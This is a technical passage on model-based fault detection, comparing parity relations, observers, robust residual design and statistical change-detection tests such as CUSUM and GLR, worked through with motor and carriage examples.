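Gustafsson's *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection* demonstrates this sensitivity to measurement noise on a simulated electric motor with angle and speed sensors. The two possible faults were an offset in the input voltage and an offset in the speed sensor. Using windows of two samples, Gustafsson designed two residuals that each respond to only one of the faults. Without measurement noise, the residuals identified both faults correctly, apart from a brief transient. With noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221, diagnosis from the same residuals became more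 or less random.

Much of the error came from ignoring the noise distribution. Still using a window of two samples, Gustafsson rescaled the residual by its noise covariance and chose the fault whose direction was closest. The calculated probability of confusing the two faults was then 0.5%, and it fell quickly as the window grew. He adds that most practitioners instead filter the signals before or after computing the residual, which also causes delay.

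### Why observers and parity relations are equivalent

A parity relation looks at a fixed window of data, while an observer carries an estimate forward indefinitely. Yet for the running example, a few lines of algebra turn one into the other. Substituting x̂(k) = y(k) − r(k) into the observer's update equation gives

r(k+1) = (0.9 − L) r(k) + p(k+1)

The observer's residual is the parity residual p passed through a smoothing filter, and the observer gain L sets the amount of smoothing. At L = 0.4, each observer residual is half the previous one plus the latest parity residual, which doubles the effect of a steady fault. Subtracting half the previous observer residual from the current one recovers p.

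Nyberg proves that every linear residual generator that responds to faults but not to commands or disturbances is a ratio of polynomials in the time-shift operator. The numerator must be a parity relation, but the designer can choose any stable denominator. For noisy plants, Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* (2005) shows that a Kalman filter applied to a window of data produces a residual in the parity space, provided no unknown disturbance acts on the plant. If one does, a further projection removes its effect from the residual.

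The equivalence between parity relations and observers means that neither method can find a fault that the other must miss. Consider the carriage from the previous section, whose position grows by 0.1 times the speed at each step. If its position sensor develops a constant offset, the offset violates the relation between successive positions only at the step when it begins. After that, both position readings contain the same offset, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. No observer gain can produce a lasting residual either, because a carriage with the offset gives the same readings as a healthy carriage that started somewhere else. Nyberg therefore treats detectability as a property of the plant and not of the residual generator.

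Parity relations and observers still differ in practice. A parity relation needs no initial estimate, and a disturbance stops affecting it once the window has passed. It is only a weighted sum of recent data, and Nyberg values its simple mathematics and the fact that a single vector of free parameters covers all possible relations up to a given order. An observer smooths noise without storing a long window, and it supplies a state estimate that the controller may need anyway. Observers designed for control usually react faster than the plant, but Nyberg sees no reason to follow that rule in fault detection, where slower filtering often helps.

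### More sensors or more equations

Extra sensors add weight, wiring and maintenance, while a parity relation adds only software. Mulcare and colleagues studied this tradeoff for an aircraft that would quickly become unflyable without angle-of-attack feedback. They kept ordinary voting until only two sensors of a kind remained, and used an observer as a tie-breaker if those two disagreed. They calculated that the observer improved reliability by three orders of magnitude in a system with two sensors of each kind. A system with three of each would gain much less, since it would rarely use the tie-breaker. NASA's flight tests on an F-8, covered in a later section, also used two sensors of each kind.

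The software adds work for engineers, who must test it, show the certifying authority that it is safe, and update the model as the aircraft's speed, altitude and weight change. In the Lockheed simulations, the observer matched the sensors well even after several had failed, but its equations were exactly those of the simulated aircraft. Mulcare and colleagues largely did not address how to update the model. They concluded that the choice between the software and conventional sensor redundancy was mainly economic, because conventional redundancy was already reliable enough.

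A model cannot replace every redundant sensor. An observer can predict an aircraft's pitch rate from the positions of its control surfaces, but no equation predicts how a pilot will move the stick, so the sensors that read the pilot's commands still need duplicates.

Common-cause failures are a reason to use analytical redundancy, provided it runs all the time. Ice that blocks every angle-of-attack sensor need not affect the fuel record or the accelerometers. An observer used only when sensors disagree would not have helped at Perpignan, because sensors 1 and 2 agreed and there would have been no tie to break even after the computer voted out sensor 3. The reliability calculation by Mulcare and colleagues also rests on the assumption that only one fault occurs at a time.

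Analytical redundancy has its own common cause of failure, the model. An error in one coefficient affects every residual that uses it, so adding more such residuals gives no independent confirmation. How serious this is depends on the relation. Chow contrasts two links between an aircraft's velocity and its acceleration. The first is that acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, which is certain. The second is through the aerodynamic forces that produce the acceleration, which are known only from experiments and can be rather inaccurate. A residual based on the first link gives fewer false alarms, but like the pendulum relation that only compares two sensors, it cannot reveal that the aerodynamic model is wrong.

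A controller whose proof depends on its dynamics model therefore needs a dynamic residual even with sensor voting, but voting can narrow down the cause of an alarm. Suppose the motor has three speed sensors and p(k+1) stays below zero. If one sensor has drifted away from the others, it is the likely cause. If all three agree, the main candidates are the weak actuator, the wrong coefficient, and any fault that could have affected all three sensors at once.

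## Filters that ignore unmodeled dynamics but respond to faults

A weak actuator and a wrong coefficient both push the motor's residual below zero, and at constant command, changing the observer gain or lengthening the parity window doesn't separate them. In the 1980s, control engineers began designing residuals that respond to faults but not to model errors. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983) explains why this differs from making a controller robust. A controller should keep errors small and damp rapid changes, whereas a fault detector has to amplify certain errors, especially their rapid onset, to raise the alarm early. The detector therefore also amplifies model errors that resemble faults.

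For a linear plant, Chen splits the residual into three terms. Leaving out noise,

r = G_f f + G_d d + G_m u

where f is the fault, d the disturbance and u the command. Each G is a transfer function, which describes how a signal affects the residual over time. G_m comes from the difference between the plant's true response to commands and the modeled one, and it is zero if the model is perfect.

The last term grows in proportion to the command, so model errors matter most when the command is large. With an observer gain of 0.4, a true coefficient of 0.88 gave the motor a steady residual of −0.033 at u = 1, half the standard deviation of the noise. At u = 3 the residual is −0.1, the same as when the actuator loses half its effect at u = 1. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this fault at u = 1 will therefore give false alarms whenever the healthy motor runs fast. Chen notes that during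 large maneuvers there may be no fixed threshold with acceptable rates of both false alarms and missed detections. One remedy is a threshold that rises with the command, which the next section covers. The methods below change the residual instead.

### Removing a disturbance exactly

Sheikhi and colleagues define exact decoupling by two requirements. Without faults or noise, the residual must be zero for every disturbance and every command. A fault must make the residual nonzero, even while a disturbance is acting.

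An unknown-input observer can achieve this if the designer knows the direction in which each disturbance pushes the state. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix E:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k) + F f(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The designer does not need to know how large d is or how it varies. The observer uses the model only for the part of the state that the disturbance cannot push directly, and takes the rest from the sensors:

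z(k+1) = N z(k) + T B u(k) + K y(k)

x̂(k) = z(k) + H y(k)

Here T = I − HC, and the designer chooses H, N and K. If N T + K C = T A, the estimation error follows

e(k+1) = N e(k) + T E d(k) + T F f(k)

The disturbance drops out if T E = 0, which means H C E = E. Chen proves that a suitable H exists exactly when

rank(CE) = rank(E)

where the rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. In other words, each independent disturbance must have its own immediate effect on the measurements. There is also a second condition: any part of the remaining dynamics that the sensors cannot see must die out by itself, or the estimation error would not decay.

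The rank condition means that a designer with m independent sensors can remove at most m disturbances. Fault detection needs at least one more sensor than there are disturbances. If the disturbances can push the readings in all m directions, any set of readings could result from disturbances alone, so no residual can reveal a fault.

The motor, with one state and one sensor, is such a case. Treating the coefficient error as a disturbance d(k) = −0.02 x(k) gives E = 1. The rank condition holds, and the only solution is H = 1, which gives T = 0. The estimate then equals the sensor reading, so the residual y − x̂ is always zero, regardless of the coefficient error or any fault.

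The carriage from the earlier sections also has a position sensor. The error in the friction coefficient directly affects only the speed equation, so E = (1, 0), and T keeps only the position equation. The residual now tests whether the position grows by 0.1 times the speed at each step. It would still reveal a slipping wheel or an offset in the speed sensor, but not a weak actuator, which changes the state in the same direction as the coefficient error. More speed and position sensors would not reveal a weak actuator, but a torque sensor on the motor shaft would, because engineers could compare the measured torque with the command without using the friction coefficient.

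Eigenstructure assignment achieves the same result with an ordinary Luenberger observer. The designer picks a combination of residuals that the disturbance does not affect directly, then chooses the gain L so that errors elsewhere in the state never spread into it. This makes the combination a left eigenvector of A − LC. For the carriage, the combination is the position residual alone, and the required gain is the same as in the detection filter. That gain kept the effect of a weak actuator out of the position residual, and it keeps friction errors out too. Chen describes the two methods as formally equivalent.

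Exact decoupling worked well in Chen's simulation of a chemical reactor. The reaction rate depends on temperature too nonlinearly for a linear model to capture. But the reaction changes the concentration and temperature of the product in a ratio of 1 to 20.758 regardless of its rate, so Chen treated the rate as an unknown disturbance with a known direction. One residual used the temperature minus 20.758 times the concentration, which the reaction cannot change. A second residual monitored the coolant.

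Four hours into the ten-hour runs, Chen introduced errors of up to 20% in the reactor's feed and 2% in its coolant input. The residuals stayed near zero until then, and afterward they showed whether the fault was in the feed or the coolant. This still worked when Chen changed the plant's coefficients by 0.5% to 50% without updating the observers. But the design depends on the ratio. If the true ratio were 22, each unit of concentration change would add 1.24 units to the supposedly immune combination, and the error would grow with the reaction rate.

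### Estimating the direction of a model error

The direction of a model error rarely follows so neatly from the physics. Chen wrote in 1995 that researchers had studied decoupling extensively but had not fully demonstrated that it worked on real problems. The main difficulty was that true disturbances account for only a small part of the uncertainty. Chen therefore treated the model error as a disturbance too and estimated E for it.

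How to do this depends on what the engineers know. If they know which coefficients are uncertain, they can read the directions from the equations, as Beard did. If they know only a range for each coefficient, they can pick representative errors from the ranges and place the resulting matrices side by side. The combined matrix usually has more independent directions than the sensors allow them to remove, so they apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. They then remove the largest few and tolerate the rest. The same calculation can combine the errors from several operating points into one E.

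Engineers can also estimate E from recorded data. Chen adds a slowly varying unknown vector to the state equation and uses an enlarged observer to estimate it together with the state. An SVD of the estimates collected over time gives their main directions. This observer needs as many independent measurements as state variables, which Chen considers realistic when a plant has many sensors and a simple model is good enough.

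The machine must be healthy while the engineers collect the data. If its actuator is already weak, the fault's direction becomes part of E, and the filter will ignore that fault. An E from one operating point may also be wrong at another, in which case some of the model error reaches the residual.

For a controller certified for a coefficient of 0.9, the filter should remove different effects. E should contain the disturbances that the proof already allows for, such as gusts of wind, while errors in the coefficient should remain visible. This also fails on the carriage, because a gust and a coefficient error both affect the speed, so removing the effect of the gust would hide the error.

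### Ranking parity relations by robustness

When there are too many directions to remove, the designer can still look for the residual that they affect least. Chow and Willsky did this for parity relations, by minimizing the worst case. In the notation of Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, the uncertain parameters η lie somewhere in a set K, and the designer looks for the coefficients that achieve

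min (over coefficients) max (over η in K) E[r²]

where E[r²] is the mean-square residual without a fault. The coefficients must have a fixed overall size, since otherwise setting them all to zero would be the best solution. The calculation also assumes a constant command and a plant that has settled at the matching state.

In the motor example, a very robust parity relation can still be poor at detecting faults. Suppose the motor's coefficient lies between 0.88 and 0.92, the command is 1 and there is no noise. Once the motor settles, its speed stays constant, so the difference y(k+1) − y(k) is zero for every model in the range, and no parity relation could be more robust. But a motor with a weak actuator also settles at a steady speed, so this residual reveals the fault only briefly. It also becomes nonzero whenever the command changes, even if the motor is healthy. A design for one operating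 point may therefore be useless at another, and Chow and colleagues describe each design as a complex nonlinear optimization problem.

Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985) later replaced this optimization with a single SVD. The designer represents the uncertainty by a finite list of models. Each model has its own version of the matrix O from the previous section, and a perfect parity relation for that model is perpendicular to every column of its O. The designer scales each O by the typical sizes of the state variables, places the scaled matrices side by side and computes the SVD of the combined matrix.

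The directions with the smallest singular values are the most robust parity relations. Each squared singular value equals the mean-square residual that its direction produces without a fault, summed over the listed models. One calculation ranks all the relations for a given window length, and engineers can use the ranking to compare sets of sensors. Noise enters as extra columns, so the method also favors relations that suppress it.

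For the carriage, the relation between position and speed ranks first, with a singular value of zero, because it contains no uncertain coefficient. The speed equation ranks second because its friction coefficient is uncertain. But the first relation cannot reveal a weak actuator, so the most robust residual may not detect the fault of interest.

Lou and colleagues address this in a second version of the method, where the designer also lists models of the plant after a particular failure. The calculation then searches for relations that are small for the healthy models and large for the failed ones, and it gives the maximum number of useful relations for that failure. Still, no relation can detect a change from one healthy model to another. If the healthy list includes both 0.92 and 0.88, friction that lowers the coefficient from 0.92 to 0.88 will not look like a fault.

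The ranking's reliability depends on the list of models and the scaling. If the true plant is unlike every listed model, a small singular value does not guarantee a small residual. If the designer underestimates the typical speed, errors that grow with speed will look less important than they are. Dynamics that the model omits, such as a flexible shaft, are harder to include. Lou and colleagues (1983) note that the designer can add them only with an upper limit on how many extra state variables they require.

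Jet engines were an early test case. Chen writes that their dynamics are very nonlinear and hard to model, that their sensors are the least reliable part of the system, and that there is too little space to install three of each sensor. A one-year study for NASA, *Robust detection-isolation-accommodation for sensor failures*, developed a theory of robust detection and applied it to the sensors of the F100, a fighter engine. It used statistical measures of how well a parity relation separates healthy from faulty data to find the most robust relations and to compare detection schemes. The study interpreted the result as decentralized fault detection, in which separate relations replace a single model of the whole engine.

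Other work that grew out of NASA's engine program tried to make the estimator itself robust. Chen reports that Emami-Naeini and colleagues added integral action, which gradually corrects the estimates for steady offsets between model and engine. The estimates tracked the engine better, but slow sensor drifts became harder to detect, so the designers adjusted how quickly the correction acted to balance the two.

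NASA also demonstrated sensor fault detection on a full-scale F100 engine, but with a different algorithm from the study's optimized parity relations. In *A Real Time Microcomputer Implementation of Sensor Failure Detection for Turbofan Engines*, DeLaat and Merrill (1989) report that the algorithm detected, isolated and compensated for sensor failures, and that they implemented it in real time on a microprocessor-based control computer. This is good evidence that analytical redundancy can work on a real engine, but it does not show that the optimized relations would have done better than simpler ones.

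### Fault gain against disturbance gain

A further approach compares how strongly faults and disturbances affect the residual. The H∞ norm of a transfer function is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, and the H₋ index ("H-minus") is the smallest. The designer maximizes the ratio

J = ‖G_f‖₋ / ‖G_d‖∞

so that even the least visible fault stands out as far as possible from the worst disturbance. Designers usually calculate the H₋ index over a limited range of frequencies, because most plants barely respond to very rapid faults.

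The best filter rescales the residual so that disturbances have a gain of one in every direction and at every frequency. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for a window of data and calls it the unified solution. The filter depends only on how the disturbances enter, not on the fault.

For example, suppose a residual has two components. Disturbances of size 1 can push the first by up to 4 and the second by up to 0.5, while a certain fault of size 1 pushes them by 2 and 1. The fault's effect has length 2.2 and the worst disturbance's has length 4, so the ratio of fault to disturbance is 0.56. Dividing each component by its disturbance gain (4 and 0.5) changes these lengths to 2.1 and 1, which makes the ratio almost four times as large. If disturbances did not affect one of the components,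 the designer could use that component alone, which would be exact decoupling.

The motor's weak actuator and coefficient error enter the same equation and reach the residual by the same path, so at any given frequency a linear filter amplifies or weakens both equally and cannot improve the ratio between them. Filtering helps only if the two vary at different rates.

To set a threshold, the designer must also know how large the disturbances can be. For model errors, this requires a limit on the machine's operating range. If the motor's speed never exceeds 1, the coefficient error acts like a disturbance of at most 0.02. At a speed of 2.5 it acts like a disturbance of 0.05, so a healthy motor may trigger an alarm whose threshold was set for speeds up to 1. A designer who allows for speeds up to 10 must tolerate disturbances of 0.2. But at u = 1 the complete loss of the actuator amounts to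 only 0.1, so a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms would miss it. A later section covers observers that use such bounds directly.

### When the noise distribution is uncertain

Bounds don't account for how likely each disturbance is. Many designers therefore assume Gaussian noise and calculate the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues call this assumption fragile. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm in 0.27% of samples. With a Laplace distribution of the same standard deviation, which produces large values more often, the rate is 1.4%. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the rate could be as high as 11%, and guaranteeing 0.27% would require a threshold of about 19 standard deviations.

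Distributionally robust filters are a compromise between designing for one distribution and designing for all of them. The designer collects residuals from fault-free operation and considers every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of this sample. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The designer then makes the residual as sensitive to faults as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a set limit for every distribution considered.

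Earlier designs of this kind maximized overall sensitivity to unknown faults. Feng and colleagues also required the filter to detect a known critical fault with at least a given probability. This required probability may fall in proportion to the distance between the true distribution and the sample. They tested the design on a simulated three-tank system and a real lithium-ion battery cell. In both cases, detecting the known fault conflicted substantially with detecting unknown ones.

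These designs need independent fault-free samples and a well-chosen radius, the largest distance they allow for. If the radius is too small, the true distribution may lie outside it, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. If it is too large, the design also limits alarms for some real faults. Suppose engineers collect samples from the motor with coefficient 0.88 at u = 1, where the mean residual is −0.033. To cover operation at u = 3, where the mean is −0.1, they need a radius of 0.067. But an actuator loss of 40% at u = 1 also moves the mean to −0.1. The limit on false alarms then applies to that fault too, so a detector that tests one residual value at a time will almost never report it.

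Fault-free samples also contain any model error present when they were collected, so the design treats the motor's mean of −0.033 as normal. This prevents false alarms, but if a controller were certified for a coefficient of 0.9, there would be no warning that the true value is 0.88. Engineers who need that warning should first check whether the samples average to zero, as they would if the model and the sensors were correct.

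## Thresholds and sequential tests on residuals

How often a threshold gives false alarms depends on how often the detector applies it. Suppose a detector compares the motor's residual with a fixed threshold 20 times a second, and noise alone exceeds the threshold with a probability of 0.001 each time. The detector makes 72,000 comparisons an hour, so it raises 72 false alarms an hour on average.

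The calculations below use z, the motor's Kalman innovation divided by its standard deviation, with the sign chosen so that a weak actuator raises z. While the model holds, z is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and successive values are independent. At a command of 1, losing a third of the actuator's effect eventually shifts the mean of z to about 1.

A threshold of 3.1 gives the 72 false alarms an hour. To reduce these to one in 1,000 hours, engineers must raise the threshold to about 5.6. The detector then takes more than five hours on average to detect the weak actuator, because noise must push z from about 1 to above 5.6 in a single sample. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute such slowness to "information loss", since the rule ignores all earlier samples. They add that, for a given false-alarm rate, a single-sample rule has the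 best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

The chance that an alarm indicates a fault depends on how often faults occur, as well as on the false-alarm probability per sample. With 72 false alarms an hour and one fault a year, almost every alarm would be false. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2026), in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems*, write that a residual above their two-standard-deviation threshold implies a fault probability of more than 95%, but 95% is the chance that a healthy residual stays below the threshold.

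### The chi-square test

When there are several residuals or several samples, engineers can combine them into one number. For a residual vector r with covariance S, the statistic is

q = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

If r is Gaussian with mean zero and S is correct, q is the sum of the squares of n independent standard Gaussian variables, where n is the number of components of r. It therefore follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, and a standard table gives the threshold for any false-alarm probability. For two components, Gustafsson shows that the length of the normalized residual exceeds h with probability e^(−h²/2), so a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires h = 3.7. He uses the central limit theorem to justify the Gaussian assumption for long windows, where each residual sums many noise terms.

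The chi-square test requires no knowledge of the fault, which makes it less sensitive to any particular one. Over 25 samples of z, the sum of squares averages 25 for a healthy motor, and the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 is 52.6. The weak actuator raises the average to 50, so the test detects it in only about 39% of windows. A test on the mean of the same 25 samples would detect it in about 97%, because it checks only for a shift in one direction. The chi-square test can also detect a change in the noise variance, which would not show up in the mean.

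The threshold depends heavily on the assumed covariance. If the true noise variance is 20% higher than assumed, the false-alarm probability for 25 samples rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee suggest calculating this probability for both an underestimated and an overestimated covariance. They also note that a longer window delays the alarm.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed window collects the same number of samples however clear the evidence is. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which stops as soon as the data favor one hypothesis strongly enough. After each sample, the test updates the likelihood ratio λ, the probability density of all the data so far if there is a fault, divided by their density if there is none. For a shift of size δ in z, the update is

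ln λ(k) = ln λ(k−1) + δ z(k) − δ²/2

The designer chooses the probability α of a false alarm and the probability β of a missed detection. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the approximate limits for λ. The test indicates a fault when λ reaches (1 − β)/α, indicates a healthy machine when λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues with another sample.

With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits on ln λ are 4.5 and −2.3. If the shift is 1, ln λ rises by an average of 0.5 per sample with the fault and falls by 0.5 without it. The test then takes an average of about eight samples with the fault and between four and five without it, ignoring overshoot past the limits. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would take 13.

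The SPRT assumes that the fault was present from the first sample or not at all, but a monitored machine usually starts healthy and fails later. If engineers removed the lower limit and kept the test running, 1,000 healthy samples would bring ln λ down to about −500. After a fault, it would take another 1,000 samples for ln λ to return to zero. Restarting the test after each "healthy" result avoids this delay. The F-8 flight tests covered later used a modified SPRT.

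### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, never lets the sum fall below zero:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + ln [f₁(z(k)) / f₀(z(k))])

Here f₀ is the density of z without the fault and f₁ its density with the fault. The detector raises an alarm when W passes a limit. Cutting the sum off at zero has the same effect as choosing the onset time that best fits the data, as Xie and colleagues explain. For a Gaussian shift of δ, dividing by δ gives a simpler form:

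C(k) = max(0, C(k−1) + z(k) − a)

where a = δ/2 is the allowance, the amount subtracted from each sample. The detector stores a single number and updates it with an addition, a subtraction and a comparison. To find shifts in the other direction, it runs a second sum on −z.

The designer needs to know the direction and approximate size of the shift. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a small allowance suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and a common default is 0.5, which targets a shift of one standard deviation.

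An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the mean number of samples before an alarm. If m is the mean of z and h is the limit, let Δ = m − a and b = h + 1.166. The mean run length, starting from C = 0, is then

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

or b² when Δ is zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a healthy motor has Δ = −0.5 and b = 6.166, which gives 938 samples between false alarms. With a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the alarm comes after about 10 samples.

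More exact calculations agree closely. The statistics software JMP computes run lengths by solving an integral equation, as described in its *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026). For the same settings, JMP lists a run length of 465 samples without a shift and 10.4 with a shift of one standard deviation. The 465 is for a chart that monitors both directions and so raises false alarms about twice as often as a one-directional chart, whose run length would be about 930 samples.

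The limit of 5 comes from factory quality control, where an inspector may take one sample an hour, so a mean of 938 samples between false alarms is more than five weeks. At the motor's 20 samples a second, it is only 47 seconds. To average 1,000 hours between false alarms, the motor's detector needs a limit of about 16.2. It then detects the weak actuator after about 33 samples, or 1.6 seconds, while a single-sample threshold with the same false-alarm rate takes more than five hours.

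### The limit on detection speed

No other test can be much faster at the same false-alarm rate. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden developed the first theory of this tradeoff for the worst case, in a 1971 paper. Let γ be the required mean number of samples between false alarms. Lorden measured delay by its average after the change, assuming that the change comes at the worst possible time and follows the worst possible healthy data. As γ becomes large, this delay is at least approximately

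ln γ / I

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that each sample adds to the log-likelihood ratio after the change. For a shift of δ in z, I = δ²/2. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules that are optimal in this limit, and CUSUM is one of them. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion when the samples are independent and both distributions are known.

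For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 samples of delay. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, and the section on slow drift covers much smaller shifts. The bound is accurate only for how fast the delay grows with γ. It gives 13.7 samples at γ = 938, where CUSUM's actual delay is 10.3, and 36.2 at γ = 72 million, where the actual delay is 32.8. The gap stays at about 3.4 samples, so it matters less as false alarms become rarer.

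Lorden's criterion penalizes each additional sample of delay equally. That may not suit an unstable plant like the pendulum, whose deviation grows by a certain factor at each step once control is lost. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a CUSUM variant for penalties that grow by a factor β per sample, which adds ln β to the sum at each step. For β = 1.1 and a shift of 1, this reduces the allowance from 0.5 to about 0.4, so the detector reacts sooner but needs a higher limit to keep the same false-alarm rate.

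The right value of γ depends on what happens after an alarm. *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) considers a machine that switches to a backup after an alarm. The machine can fail because the detector misses a fault or the backup breaks down. Suppose a fault occurs on one mission in 10,000 and the backup fails on 1% of the missions that use it. False alarms on 1% of missions would then cause as many failures as having no detector. The same tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms applies to a certified controller that hands over to a simpler one.

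### A small model error causes many false alarms

These run lengths assume that the healthy residual averages exactly zero, but an unmodeled effect can shift its mean. In the motor at u = 1, a true coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.9 gives the residual a mean of 0.25 standard deviations. The table shows how a mean of this size affects a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5.

| Mean of z | Mean samples to alarm, limit 5 | Mean time to alarm at 20 samples a second, limit 16.2 |
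|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy, correct model) | 938 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.25 (coefficient about 0.89) | 142 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 (coefficient 0.88) | 38 | 15 seconds |
| 1 (a third of the actuator's effect lost) | 10 | 1.6 seconds |

The bias makes false alarms almost seven times as frequent at a limit of 5 and about 1,500 times as frequent at a limit of 16.2, because the run length grows exponentially with the product of the limit and the distance between the mean of z and the allowance. A bias of half the allowance halves that distance and therefore the exponent, which reduces a very long run length to roughly its square root. When the bias equals the allowance, the run length no longer grows exponentially with the limit, so raising the limit helps only slightly.

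The slow single-sample threshold of 5.6 is much less affected, with a bias of 0.25 shortening its time between false alarms from 1,000 hours to about 250. CUSUM finds weak faults quickly because it adds up small deviations, but it also adds up small model errors.

A designer can compensate by adding the largest expected bias to the allowance. With an allowance of 0.75 and a limit of 5, a healthy motor with a bias of 0.25 again runs for 938 samples between false alarms. But the detection delay now depends on the actual bias. A fault that adds 1 to the mean of z takes about 10 samples to detect if the bias is 0.25, 17 if there is no bias, and 38 if the bias is −0.25.

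However, an alarm at 0.89 is correct for a controller whose proof assumed 0.9. A CUSUM with the higher limit would detect this error in 40 minutes if the motor kept running at u = 1.

### Correlated residuals

Correlation between successive residuals also shortens the time between false alarms, even if the mean is zero. Suppose, for example, that the detector runs at twice the sensor's rate and processes each value of z twice. Each pair of updates adds 2(z − 0.5) to the sum, which is equivalent to running an ordinary CUSUM on the original values with half the limit. Halving the limit from 5 to 2.5 in Siegmund's approximation gives 69 pairs, or 138 samples, between false alarms instead of 938. A fault with a shift of 1 still takes about 11 samples to detect. For a detector with a limit of 16.2, the time between false alarms falls from 1,000 hours to 36 minutes.

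More generally, the false-alarm rate depends on the variance of the sum of many residuals, not the variance of a single one. If the correlation between two residuals is multiplied by ρ for each step between them, the variance of the sum is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times its value for independent residuals. At ρ = 1/3 this factor is 2, as in the example above, so the effect is similar. Negative correlation makes false alarms rarer than calculated for independent residuals.

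Engineers can avoid correlated residuals by using the innovations of a Kalman filter, which are white if the filter's noise description is right. Correlation also matters for windowed chi-square tests. In Doostmohammadian and Rabiee's design, the threshold for the windowed test assumes independent samples, but the vehicle observers' gains are chosen for stability and fault isolation, which does not make the residuals white.

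### The generalized likelihood ratio test

CUSUM requires an assumed shift size and treats the shift as constant once it begins. Willsky and Jones (1976) removed both restrictions with the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test for linear systems whose state jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time. The test uses one Kalman filter, designed for the fault-free system. Because the system is linear, a fault of size ν that begins at time θ adds ν g(k, θ) to the innovation at time k, where g is the effect of a fault of size one. The designer can compute g in advance from the model.

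For a single sensor with innovation r and innovation variance S, the detector computes two sums over the samples since θ:

d = Σ g(k, θ) r(k) / S

c = Σ g(k, θ)² / S

The best estimate of the fault's size is d/c, and the test statistic is

ℓ = d² / c

The detector repeats this for every possible fault type and onset time. If the largest ℓ exceeds a threshold, the diagnosis is the corresponding fault type, onset time and size.

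For the weak actuator at a constant command of 1, g is −0.1, then −0.15, then −0.175, and settles at −0.2. If the actuator loses half its effect, ℓ averages about 19.5 after 10 samples, and the size estimate averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. For a healthy motor and one fixed onset time, ℓ averages 1 and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. But the detector takes the largest ℓ over many onset times, so a threshold from the chi-square table would give more false alarms than intended.

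The GLR test therefore requires a model of how each fault type would develop in the residual, but not the fault's onset time or size. In principle the amount of computation grows without limit, because each new sample adds another possible onset time. Willsky notes that designers usually consider only a sliding window of recent onset times. A longer window collects more information about weak faults but requires more computation. With three fault types and 100 onset times, the motor's detector updates 300 correlations per sample. This is a small load for a modern processor, and each correlation is much simpler than an additional Kalman filter.

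Model error also affects these sums. For a fault type that shifts the residual by a constant amount, a bias of 0.25 standard deviations raises the average ℓ to about 7 for an assumed onset 100 samples ago and to 26 for one 400 samples ago. A smaller model error can therefore trigger an alarm when the window is longer. Willsky also found that a GLR test designed for added offsets often detects changes in parameters, such as a sensor's gain, although the estimated size is then meaningless. An alarm therefore does not prove that the best-fitting fault type is the real cause.

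### Persistence rules

A persistence rule requires the residual to stay beyond the threshold for several samples in a row, like the 5 seconds of altitude disagreement in the Boeing 737. Willsky recommends such rules for reducing false alarms from spurious and unmodeled events, such as a single corrupted reading. If samples are independent and each has a 0.001 probability of exceeding the threshold without a fault, requiring two in a row reduces the 72 false alarms an hour to one every 14 hours, and requiring three reduces them to one every 19 months or so.

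The detection delay depends on the size of the fault. If a fault shifts z by 4, the detector that requires three samples in a row above 3.1 takes about five samples on average to detect it. If the shift is 1, z exceeds the threshold in only 1.8% of samples, so detection takes more than two hours on average. A fault that never lasts more than two samples goes undetected. An oscillating fault can also go undetected, because the residual keeps returning through zero and resetting the count. Airbus's detector for oscillating control surfaces therefore counts oscillations instead.

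How much persistence rules help also depends on whether successive residuals are independent. If the detector processes every value twice, requiring two consecutive threshold crossings changes nothing, because any noise spike above the threshold is counted twice. A lasting model error large enough to keep the residual above the threshold will satisfy any persistence rule.

### Thresholds that widen with activity

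The effect of a model error often grows with the command, so designers can raise the threshold as the command grows. Nyberg and Frisk report that aircraft designers can store thresholds in a table indexed by altitude and speed. *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1988) derives a variable threshold from a description of the modeling error. Its "threshold selector" is a nonlinear inequality whose solution defines which sensor failures are detectable despite that error. Related designs start with a baseline threshold that covers sensor noise and raise it as the input becomes more active.

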